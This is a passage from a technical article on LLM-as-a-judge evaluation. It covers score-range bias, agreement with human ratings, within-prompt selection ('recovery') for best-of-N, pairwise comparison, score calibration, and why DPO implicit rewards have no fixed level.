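If the trouble is that the judge doesn't connect a good answer with the top of the range, the prompt can make the connection. Kim and colleagues tried two additions. One listed every allowed score (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2). The other told the judge to use the maximum for a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum for a completely incorrect one, and values in between for partly correct ones. This table gives the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that were more than 10 points from the 0–5 score:

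| Benchmark | Range only | With a list of allowed scores | With an instruction on the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The instruction nearly solved the problem on MATH-500 but mostly failed on Arena-Hard, where the judge gave the maximum score to only 24.2% of answers. "Perfect" has a clear meaning for a maths solution, but hardly any chat reply is perfect, so a judge that takes the word literally will rarely give the top score. For open-ended tasks, it would probably be better to define the top score by a standard that some answers can meet, such as having nothing the reader would need to fix. The tests covered only three awkward ranges, so the benefit on 0–5 or 0–100 could be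 much smaller.

### Differences between judges

Stronger judges' scores changed less when the range was awkward, though not in every model family. Kim and colleagues compared seventeen judges' scores on 0–5 with their scores on 0.74–1.48, using GPQA and AIME. The share of answers whose scores moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 22.7% for GPT-5-mini, 94.0% for Llama-3.1-70B and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen3 family, the share was lower for the 8-billion-parameter model (15.7%) than for the 32-billion-parameter model (21.0%).

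A model's ability to separate correct from incorrect answers on one range is no evidence that its rescaled scores will stay the same on another. Llama-3.1-70B scored correct answers above incorrect ones 88.8% of the time, counting ties as half, but its rescaled scores changed by 41 points on average between the two ranges. One possible cause is that it tends to write 1.0 for a good answer, which rescales to only 35 on this scale.

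The language of the prompt also mattered. When GPT-5-mini scored English answers to Arena-Hard using a Korean prompt, the share of answers whose scores moved by more than 10 points on the 0.74–1.48 scale rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* describes a different test, which keeps the range but reverses its meaning, so that 1 is excellent and 5 is very poor. Subtracting each score from 6 puts it back on the usual scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should then agree with its original scores about as often as it does on a repeat run without the reversal. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90% of the time on a repeat run, but only 65% of the time after the reversal. Agreement fell from 98% to 81% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80% to 76% for GPT-5-mini, so most of GPT-5-mini's disagreement was ordinary noise. Gemma-4-31B was one of the judges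 most affected by the reversal, but would have looked like one of the least affected without the repeat runs.

### Agreement with people on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Choosing the best range requires comparing the scores with a reference, such as human ratings, because scores can be consistent across ranges and still be wrong. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people on three common ranges. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Every rater used all three ranges, and the students did so in separate sessions about a week or more apart. Raters could give fractional scores on every range, so a wider range didn't automatically offer more possible scores.

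They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient. Here it compares two columns of numbers, the average human score for each item and the average judge score. In terms of variances, it is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

The first term is how much the items really differ, the second is how much the two raters' averages differ, and the third is the remaining disagreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the coefficient falls when the judges are uniformly harsher than the people. In Lyu and Thompson's example, the judge scored each of the five case summaries 4 points below the worker, so the ordinary correlation is 1. The variance between items is 2.5 and the variance between the two raters' averages is 8, so the intraclass correlation is 2.5 / (2.5 + 8), or 0.24.

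The human-judge agreement was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The paper's subtitle says that alignment is highest on the 0–5 scale, and for the pooled figures that is true. The results by benchmark are less tidy:

| Benchmark | Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
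| MoralChoice | Moral choices | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | News summaries | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Chat answers | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

The best range also depended on the judge. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed better with people on 0–5 than on 0–100 (0.696 against 0.624), while Mistral-7B did better on 0–100 (0.643 against 0.596).

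The low figures at the bottom of the table can occur even when the judges' scores are close to the human scores. On MT-Bench with the 0–5 scale, the average gap between the two was 8.5% of the range, smaller than the 10.2% on STS-B. If the items within a benchmark differ little in quality, $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is small and even modest errors lower the coefficient.

### Is the difference between 0–5 and 0–100 real?

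Li and colleagues don't give error margins for these coefficients, but the standard Fisher transformation gives rough ones. It converts each coefficient $r$ to $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.082 for 150 items. The 95% intervals are then about 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0–5 scale and 0.79 to 0.88 for the 0–100 scale, so they overlap almost completely.

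The overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference between 0–5 and 0–100, because the same raters scored the same items on both ranges. An unusually difficult set of items would lower both coefficients together, so the gap between them is more certain than the coefficients themselves. However, the gap in $z$ is only 0.046. It would be significant at the 5% level only if the sampling errors of the two coefficients had a correlation above roughly 0.96, which is unlikely. The evidence therefore doesn't show that 0–5 is better than 0–100. The gap between 0–5 and 0–10 is larger and would be significant with a correlation of about 0.55, so that difference may well be real.

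Random variation in the judges' output adds to the doubt. Li and colleagues reran two judges at four temperatures. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, with no clear trend. That spread is about six times the 0.013 difference between the pooled figures for 0–5 and 0–100. Averaging six judges reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

The benchmark results are weaker still, because each uses only 25 items. The interval for MT-Bench on 0–5 runs from about 0.15 to 0.76, so it would be a mistake to choose 0–10 for chat answers based on that table.

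Even if 0–10 really was worse in this experiment, the cause may be the people rather than the judges, since the people changed ranges too. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other two ranges. One or two people who used the 0–10 scale differently could have caused much of the drop. Stureborg and colleagues provide some evidence in favor of a 1–10 scale, which gave better average results than 1–100 (0.428 against 0.383).

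### Shifted ranges and contrastive decoding

The problems so far mostly concern the level of the scores, and their order can be more stable. When GPT-5-mini scored eight models of very different ability on six ranges, Kim and colleagues found that the 0.74–1.48 scale lowered the average on Arena-Hard by 9.8 points but left the ranking of the models unchanged. However, those rankings come from averages over hundreds of answers. Picking the best of four answers, or training on them, depends on the order of individual answers, and the range can affect that order a great deal when the judge is a small model.

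Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small judges rate the coherence of news summaries on four ranges with five whole-number scores each: 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. The ranges differ only by a shift, which has no effect on a rank correlation if the judge has one underlying opinion. These are the rank correlations with human ratings:

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
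|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with contrastive decoding | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.426 | 0.398 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with contrastive decoding | 0.363 | 0.390 | 0.337 | 0.408 |

Fujinuma calls this score range bias. On 2–6, the Llama judge gave most summaries a 4, which leaves little to rank them by. A smaller Llama model also gave mostly 4s. Models from the same family seem to share preferred numbers, and contrastive decoding uses this to cancel the preference. For each possible score, the method calculates

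$$\log p_{\text{main}}(s) - \lambda \log p_{\text{assistant}}(s),$$

where the assistant is a smaller model from the same family and $\lambda$ sets how much of its preference to remove. Suppose the main judge gives a summary a 50% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the assistant gives 80% and 10%. Without the correction the score is 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it becomes 5, because the main judge is much keener on a 5 than its smaller relative is.

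The method raised the average correlation over the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all of Qwen's gain came from the two ranges where it had done badly. On 1–5, the gain was only 0.002, so someone using Qwen could choose that range and skip the assistant model. Llama's best result in the table was on 3–7 without correction. The method also needs the token probabilities and some human ratings to set $\lambda$, which Fujinuma tuned separately for each range. A larger assistant can lower the correlation, probably because its scores track quality well enough that subtracting them removes useful information. With a 7-billion-parameter assistant, Qwen's correlation on 1–5 fell from 0.470 to 0.282.

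A related method needs no second model. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked judges for random numbers within the range, recorded which ones they favoured, and lowered the probability of those scores during grading. The preferences varied with the model, the range and the task described in the prompt. With the task included, the average rank correlation for five judges rose from 0.344 to 0.380 on summaries, but only from 0.130 to 0.138 on the helpfulness of chat answers. Most of the judges overused a score of 3 out of 4 on the chat answers but didn't favour 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely.

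Simply averaging scores may do about as well as a specific correction, such as reversing the scale for one of them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* averaged a normal score with a reversed one, which raised accuracy over a single score in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and benchmark. But averaging two scores reduces noise whichever way the scale runs. The mixed pair didn't clearly beat both a pair of normal scores and a pair of reversed scores in any of 20 combinations.

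### What to choose and what to report

A range that starts at 0 or 1 and ends at a round number is the safe choice. The intended use matters more in choosing between 0–5 and 0–100 than the small difference in agreement with humans. The prompt can describe every score on a 0–5 range, which helps if a particular score needs a definite meaning, as with a pass mark. A 0–100 range leaves more room to separate close answers, but judges leave many of the numbers unused, and averaging over the judge's distribution of scores recovers much of the same detail on a short range. There is no strong reason to avoid 0–10 if existing human ratings use it.

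Before relying on a range, it is worth scoring about a hundred human-marked answers twice on each of two candidate ranges. The repeat runs show how much of the variation in scores is noise. A sample of that size can't distinguish an agreement with the human marks of 0.85 from one of 0.84, but it will show whether the judge gives nearly everything a 4. The raw scores are also worth checking, because if the most common one is just below the maximum, rescaling will understate the judge's assessment of good answers.

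A published result should include the range, the wording that defines its ends, whether the judge could use fractions, and the judge's exact version. It should also include the raw scores or their distribution, since a rescaled 80 could be a carefully chosen 4 out of 5 or a 7.0 that the judge gives by habit on a scale that ends at 7.2. Rescaled scores from different ranges should be checked before they are averaged together or used in the same training set. If a project has to change ranges partway through, the judge can score a shared sample on both ranges, and the developer can then convert old scores using the observed relationship instead of the formula.

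## Testing whether scores separate answers to the same prompt

A judge that agrees well with reference ratings overall can still be bad at picking the best of several answers to one prompt. The usual check doesn't detect this because it pools all the answers in a dataset and computes one correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and others get only bad ones. If the judge's scores reflect only this difference between prompts, they will still correlate with the labels.

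### Prompt averages and deviations

Suppose a judge scores four answers to each of two prompts. On the first prompt, the answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four a 90. On the second, they have true qualities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, and the judge gives all four a 40. Over the eight answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.94, but a developer who used these scores to choose an answer to either prompt would be choosing at random.

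To separate the two abilities, split each score into a prompt average and a deviation from it:

$$s_{x,i} = m_x + d_{x,i},$$

where $s_{x,i}$ is the score of answer $i$ to prompt $x$, and $m_x$ is the average score for that prompt. All the candidates for a prompt share the same $m_x$, so the answer with the highest score is always the one with the highest deviation. Selection uses nothing else.

The labels split in the same way. If every prompt has the same number of answers, the overall correlation is

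$$r = \sqrt{B_s B_q}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_s)(1-B_q)}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

Here $B_s$ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and $B_q$ is the same share for labels. $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompt averages of scores and labels, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between their deviations from those averages. When most of the variance lies between prompts, $r_{\text{within}}$ barely affects the total correlation.

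In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers from competent Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the labels was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts.

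Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With these values in the formula, the prompt averages contribute 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and the deviations from those averages contribute 0.06. A judge with the same prompt averages but random deviations would therefore still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

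Landesberg's main measure of selection is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

The three $Q$ values are the average label of the answers picked by the judge, picked at random, and picked by always taking the answer with the best label.

The first prompt above is Landesberg's own example. The best answer has a quality of 0.90, and a random pick averages about 0.74. If the judge gives all four answers the same score, the developer must pick at random and recovery is 0%. If it gives the first two the same top score, the expected quality is 0.80 and recovery is 37%. If it scores the second answer highest, recovery is −27%, because that answer's quality of 0.70 is below the random average.

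In the main test, recovery was 21.0% (95% interval: 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the answer with the best label 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

If scores and labels followed normal distributions within each prompt and never tied, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, because a chosen answer scoring one standard deviation above average would have an expected quality $r_{\text{within}}$ standard deviations above average. Recovery would then be 27%. The measured recovery is lower, and ties probably explain much of the difference.

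The judge used only about 20 distinct scores. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of same-prompt pairs, whereas the labels tied in 16.1%. On a subset of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score 99% of the time.

Twenty levels should be plenty, since recovery fell only from 57.6% to 54.9% when Landesberg simulated rounding a continuous score to 20 levels. The problem is saturation, the crowding of scores at or near the top of the range. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, examined a public sample from the same data project and found that 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 after rescaling. Saturation varies a lot between judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two Qwen3 judges gave most maths solutions scores close to 10 out of 10, while the GPT-OSS judges used much more of the range.

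Breaking a tie doesn't guarantee choosing the right answer. Averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg doesn't explain why both accuracies are so far above 31.6%, so only the difference between them is informative. Rescoring just the top two answers when their scores were close gave nearly the same accuracy, 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

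Some ties are also reasonable, and ties matter for selection only when the answers differ in quality. In Sood's sample, the judge gave the same score to both answers in 12 of 14 pairs where they came from the same model with the same instructions, but in only 2 of 20 pairs where one answer was deliberately unhelpful.

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
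|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Recovery differs from the within-prompt correlation by at most about 6 points in every row. The tie rate predicts recovery much less well. The last four judges had similar tie rates, but their recovery ranged from 19% to 48%, so a low tie rate doesn't show that a judge is good.

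The choice of test answers can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. In practice, candidates usually come from one model and are more alike than these test answers. A pilot with four samples from a single model had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of just 2.2%, though the recovery figure is imprecise because the pilot covered only 24 prompts.

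### Where the labels came from

GPT-5, not people, labeled the answers in the main test. It scored each answer once, from 0 to 100, at temperature 1, in an earlier project by Landesberg and Narayan, as described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). The results therefore show agreement with another language model, which may share the judge's biases.

Scoring once at temperature 1 also adds random noise to the labels, so even a judge that scored every answer at its true quality couldn't reach 100% recovery. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, that judge would recover about 71%.

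It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 that made the labels. If that is right, the main test compares GPT-5 with itself, and a correlation of 0.47 is surprisingly low. The scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano, the much cheaper judge in the earlier project. Landesberg reports running the judge at temperature 0, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan say wasn't available for GPT-5. According to the public repository that Sood used, GPT-4.1-nano gave the scores and GPT-5 gave the labels. And in a later test on 40 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a recovery of 79.8%, nearly four times the 21.0% in the main test. This evidence isn't conclusive, but it is enough to doubt that the main result describes GPT-5.

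The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation doesn't depend on which model gave the scores. A smaller gap also appeared on 512 maths problems whose answers were labelled correct or incorrect, where the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when it sees them side by side. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, with a prompt that allowed the judge to answer A, B or a tie:

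| Method | Tie rate | Accuracy, counting ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the labels differed. Pairwise comparison picked a winner in almost all of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. This is some evidence that the scores missed real preferences, but if GPT-4.1-nano gave the scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, part of the gain comes from switching to a better judge. GPT-5 would also naturally agree with its own labels. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which inflated the recovery figures.

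The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge had to choose the best of four answers. Pointwise scoring took four calls per prompt, and comparing every pair took six. These are the recovery figures:

| Judge | Prompts | Pointwise scoring | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

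Comparing every pair also used more than twice as many tokens as scoring. However, these samples are small. Landesberg's interval for recovery with about 500 labelled prompts was roughly 6 points either way, which suggests about 13 points either way for 100 prompts and 21 for 40. Four comparisons also did better than six with both judges, which is suspicious. The test is decent evidence that pairwise comparison doesn't automatically help, but weak evidence that it is worse than scoring.

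Pairwise comparison might not help, partly because its verdicts can be unreliable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. The judges often picked a winner even when they gave the two answers nearly the same average score. Pairwise comparison gets rid of ties partly by forcing a choice, and some of those choices will be close to random. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on more typical answers may be more consistent.

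A more careful procedure can work well. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) chose among eight answers with a knockout tournament. In each match, each of several judges compared two answers on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the answer with more votes advanced. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and if it chose a different answer each time, its vote went to one of the two at random.

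A tournament that compares answers in pairs on specific aspects gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. The alternatives were choosing the most common answer, using an explicit reward model, and counting yes-or-no approvals on the same aspects. A general pairwise judge with the same budget did less well, so comparison alone doesn't explain the gain. For eight answers, a tournament with five aspects and both orders takes 70 judge calls, while scoring each answer once takes eight. The extra calls might be worthwhile for a difficult proof but would be excessive for most chat answers.

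### Correcting scores with human ratings

If a judge's scores don't match human ratings, a developer can fit a correction to a small sample of human-rated answers. The simplest correction maps each score to a new one without changing the order. Landesberg and Narayan used isotonic regression, which finds the closest-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. This correction reduced the error in their estimates of each model's average quality by 72%.

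This kind of correction helps measure average quality but can't improve selection, because it never ranks a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one and it leaves tied answers tied. Across the five judges in the table above, it increased the overall correlation by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

Reordering the answers requires some information besides the score. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, used the judge's written explanation. Their simplest version predicts the human rating as

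$$\hat{q} = \theta^{\top}\phi(e) + w\,b + c,$$

where $b$ is the judge's score, $e$ is its explanation, and $\phi(e)$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The regression fits $\theta$, $w$ and $c$ to human ratings. Setting $\theta$ and $c$ to zero and $w$ to one gives back the original score.

They tested it with two small judges on summaries, rated from 1 to 7, and chat answers, rated on a five-point scale:

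| Judge | Answers | Squared error, before → after | Rank correlation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | Summaries | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.315 → 0.292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries | 4.70 → 2.70 | 0.212 → 0.176 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Chat | 2.23 → 1.43 | 0.152 → 0.244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 2.19 → 1.37 | 0.186 → 0.243 |

The errors fell a lot, but the ranking got slightly worse for summaries and better for chat. Most of the improvement in the first row probably came from correcting the overall level of the scores. The corrected scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.323 with the human ratings, so they explain about 10% of the variance. Predicting the average human rating for every summary would have given a squared error of about 2.9, close to the corrected scores' 2.63, but it would be useless for choosing between summaries. The rank correlations also pool answers to different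 prompts, so even the gains on chat don't show that the judge got better at choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Another version is closer to what selection needs, because it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge scores and explains each answer separately, and the regression predicts which one people would prefer:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top}[\phi(e_1)-\phi(e_2)] + w\log(b_1/b_2) + c\big).$$

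If the scores tie, $\log(b_1/b_2)$ is zero and the preference depends on the explanations. On a dataset of good answers paired with fluent but flawed ones, this method increased accuracy from 64.8% to 78.3% for Prometheus and from 61.5% to 80.0% for Llama, using about 680 training pairs. On a broader dataset with preferences from GPT-4, Prometheus was only slightly more accurate than direct comparison of the answers (71.1% against 70.7%), and Llama was less accurate (63.5% against 71.0%). The large gains on the first dataset may partly come from learning to recognize its artificial flaws.

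A small regression can correct the scores of a judge that is too harsh, too lenient or uses too little of the range. For the simplest version, as few as 86 human ratings were enough to reduce the squared error on summaries. The regression can correct the order of answers only if its extra inputs contain information missing from the score. If the judge misses a mistake, its explanation won't include it, so the regression can't account for it.

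Extra inputs can also do harm. When Landesberg added answer length to the correction, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the share of differently scored pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 percentage points. A correction may also fail on a new model's answers. Landesberg and Narayan fitted theirs to one model's answers. It worked on three other sets of answers but overestimated the deliberately unhelpful ones by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

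### Checks before using a judge

To test a judge for selection:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from the model that will write them in practice. Leave out deliberately bad answers. About 500 prompts should give a usable estimate of recovery, while 50 will reveal only very large problems.
2. Label the answers with human ratings or an objective test. Label some of them twice to see how noisy the labels are.
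3. Subtract each prompt's average from its scores and labels, then compute the correlation. Landesberg suggests that selection becomes worthwhile at about 0.4.
4. Count ties, both between all pairs and at the top. If there are many, try the weighted mean or average several calls before changing the method.
5. Calculate recovery, breaking ties at random. Resample whole prompts to get an interval, because answers to the same prompt aren't independent.
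6. Test pairwise comparison on the same prompts with the same number of candidates and a similar budget. Run each comparison in both orders, and repeat some of them to see how often the verdict changes.
7. Fit any correction on one set of prompts and test it on another. Repeat the test when the model writing the answers changes.

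## Why an implicit reward has no fixed range

A judge score reflects both how good the answers to a prompt are in general and how one answer compares with the others. An implicit reward reflects only how the answer compares with the others, so a poor answer can have a positive implicit reward while a good answer to another prompt has a negative one.

### From the best policy to the implicit reward

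For a single prompt $x$, the training objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In symbols, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the partition function. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ gives

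$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

If we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy drops out and the average becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value the objective can reach on this prompt.

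Earlier work had already derived this solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use it without computing $Z(x)$, which would require a sum over every possible answer. Write the implicit reward as

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the optimum, the reward is $\hat r(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and for two answers to the same prompt the constant cancels:

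$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2).$$

DPO therefore puts $\hat r$ directly into the usual loss for preference pairs,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training changes the policy's probabilities until the implicit rewards fit the labels.

The cancellation works only for answers to the same prompt. For answers to different prompts, the difference in rewards also includes $\beta\log Z(x_1)-\beta\log Z(x_2)$, which the two policies' probabilities don't determine.

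### The four answers

Here is the calculation for A, B, C and D, using rescaled scores as rewards, reference probabilities of 0.25 and $\beta=0.1$:

| Answer | Score | $0.25\times e^{r/\beta}$ | Probability under the best policy | Ratio to the reference probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 3,339.9 | 0.446 | 1.783 | 0.058 |
| B | 0.90 | 2,025.8 | 0.270 | 1.082 | 0.008 |
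| C | 0.90 | 2,025.8 | 0.270 | 1.082 | 0.008 |
| D | 0.60 | 100.9 | 0.013 | 0.054 | −0.292 |

The third column adds up to $Z(x)$, about 7,492, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is 0.892. Each implicit reward is the score minus 0.892. The gap between A and D is 0.35 in both columns.

If the judge lowers every score by 30 points, the probabilities stay the same and the implicit rewards are still 0.058, 0.008, 0.008 and −0.292. Only the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ changes, falling to 0.592, and someone who has just the two policies can't see it.

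The constant is also necessary. If a developer tried to make A's implicit reward equal its score of 0.95 without it, the policy would have to give A a probability of $0.25\times e^{9.5}$, or about 3,340, when the maximum is 1. Real answers have such tiny reference probabilities that no single one would exceed 1 so obviously, but the probabilities of all the answers would still add up to more than 1. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that training the implicit reward to match the true reward without the constant makes the policy worse at writing answers.

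The constant $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers from the reference policy, so in principle it can be estimated by sampling. But a few rare answers with high rewards can dominate this average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate takes roughly $10^{40}$ samples. They avoid the problem by transforming the reward so that $Z$ has a known value. Scores between 0 and 1 are much easier to handle, because $e^{r/\beta}$ then can't exceed about 22,000 at the same $\beta$.

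### Explicit reward models have the same freedom

An explicit reward model trained on preference pairs minimises the same loss, with its own output in place of $\hat r$, so a constant added to the rewards of all answers to a prompt also cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons and can't serve as an absolute measuring device.

The reward has a separate free constant for each prompt because people compare only answers to the same prompt. We can draw each answer as a point, with a line joining any two that someone has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that if the lines connect all the points, one extra constraint, such as making the rewards sum to zero, fixes all the levels. In preference data, no line joins answers to different prompts, so each prompt's answers form a separate group with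 its own arbitrary level.

A real reward model uses one network for all prompts, so its reward levels aren't random, and similar prompts probably get similar levels. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. But the labels alone can't show whether the answers to a prompt are all good or all bad. Developers often shift the rewards after training so that their average is zero. This leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't add the missing information.

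### What zero means

The implicit reward does have a definite level, but it has nothing to do with quality. Since the policy's probabilities must sum to one, every implicit reward satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=1.$$

This condition selects exactly one reward from those that differ only by a constant per prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, such a reward always exists, so the implicit form can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. An implicit reward of zero means that the policy and the reference policy give the answer the same probability.

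If a judge gave all four answers the same score, whether 95 or 10, the best policy would equal the reference policy and every implicit reward would be zero. An answer's implicit reward also depends on the other answers the reference policy might have written. If we replaced D with another answer that scores 95, B's implicit reward would drop from 0.008 to −0.028, even though B's score would not change.

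Even the sign of an average depends on who wrote the answers. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the average implicit reward over the reference policy's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big),$$

which is negative as soon as the two policies differ. In our example it is −0.055. Over the best policy's own answers, the average is +0.026.

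This helps explain why the implicit rewards of the preferred answers often fall during DPO training, along with those of the rejected ones, even as the gap between them grows. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw this when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They had first fine-tuned the model on the preferred summaries, as is common, so those summaries resembled the reference policy's own answers, whose average implicit reward had to fall. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the preferred summaries' implicit rewards stayed above zero. A falling implicit reward therefore isn't evidence that the model has come to rank the preferred answers lower, though it does mean that the model writes them less often.

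### β sets the unit

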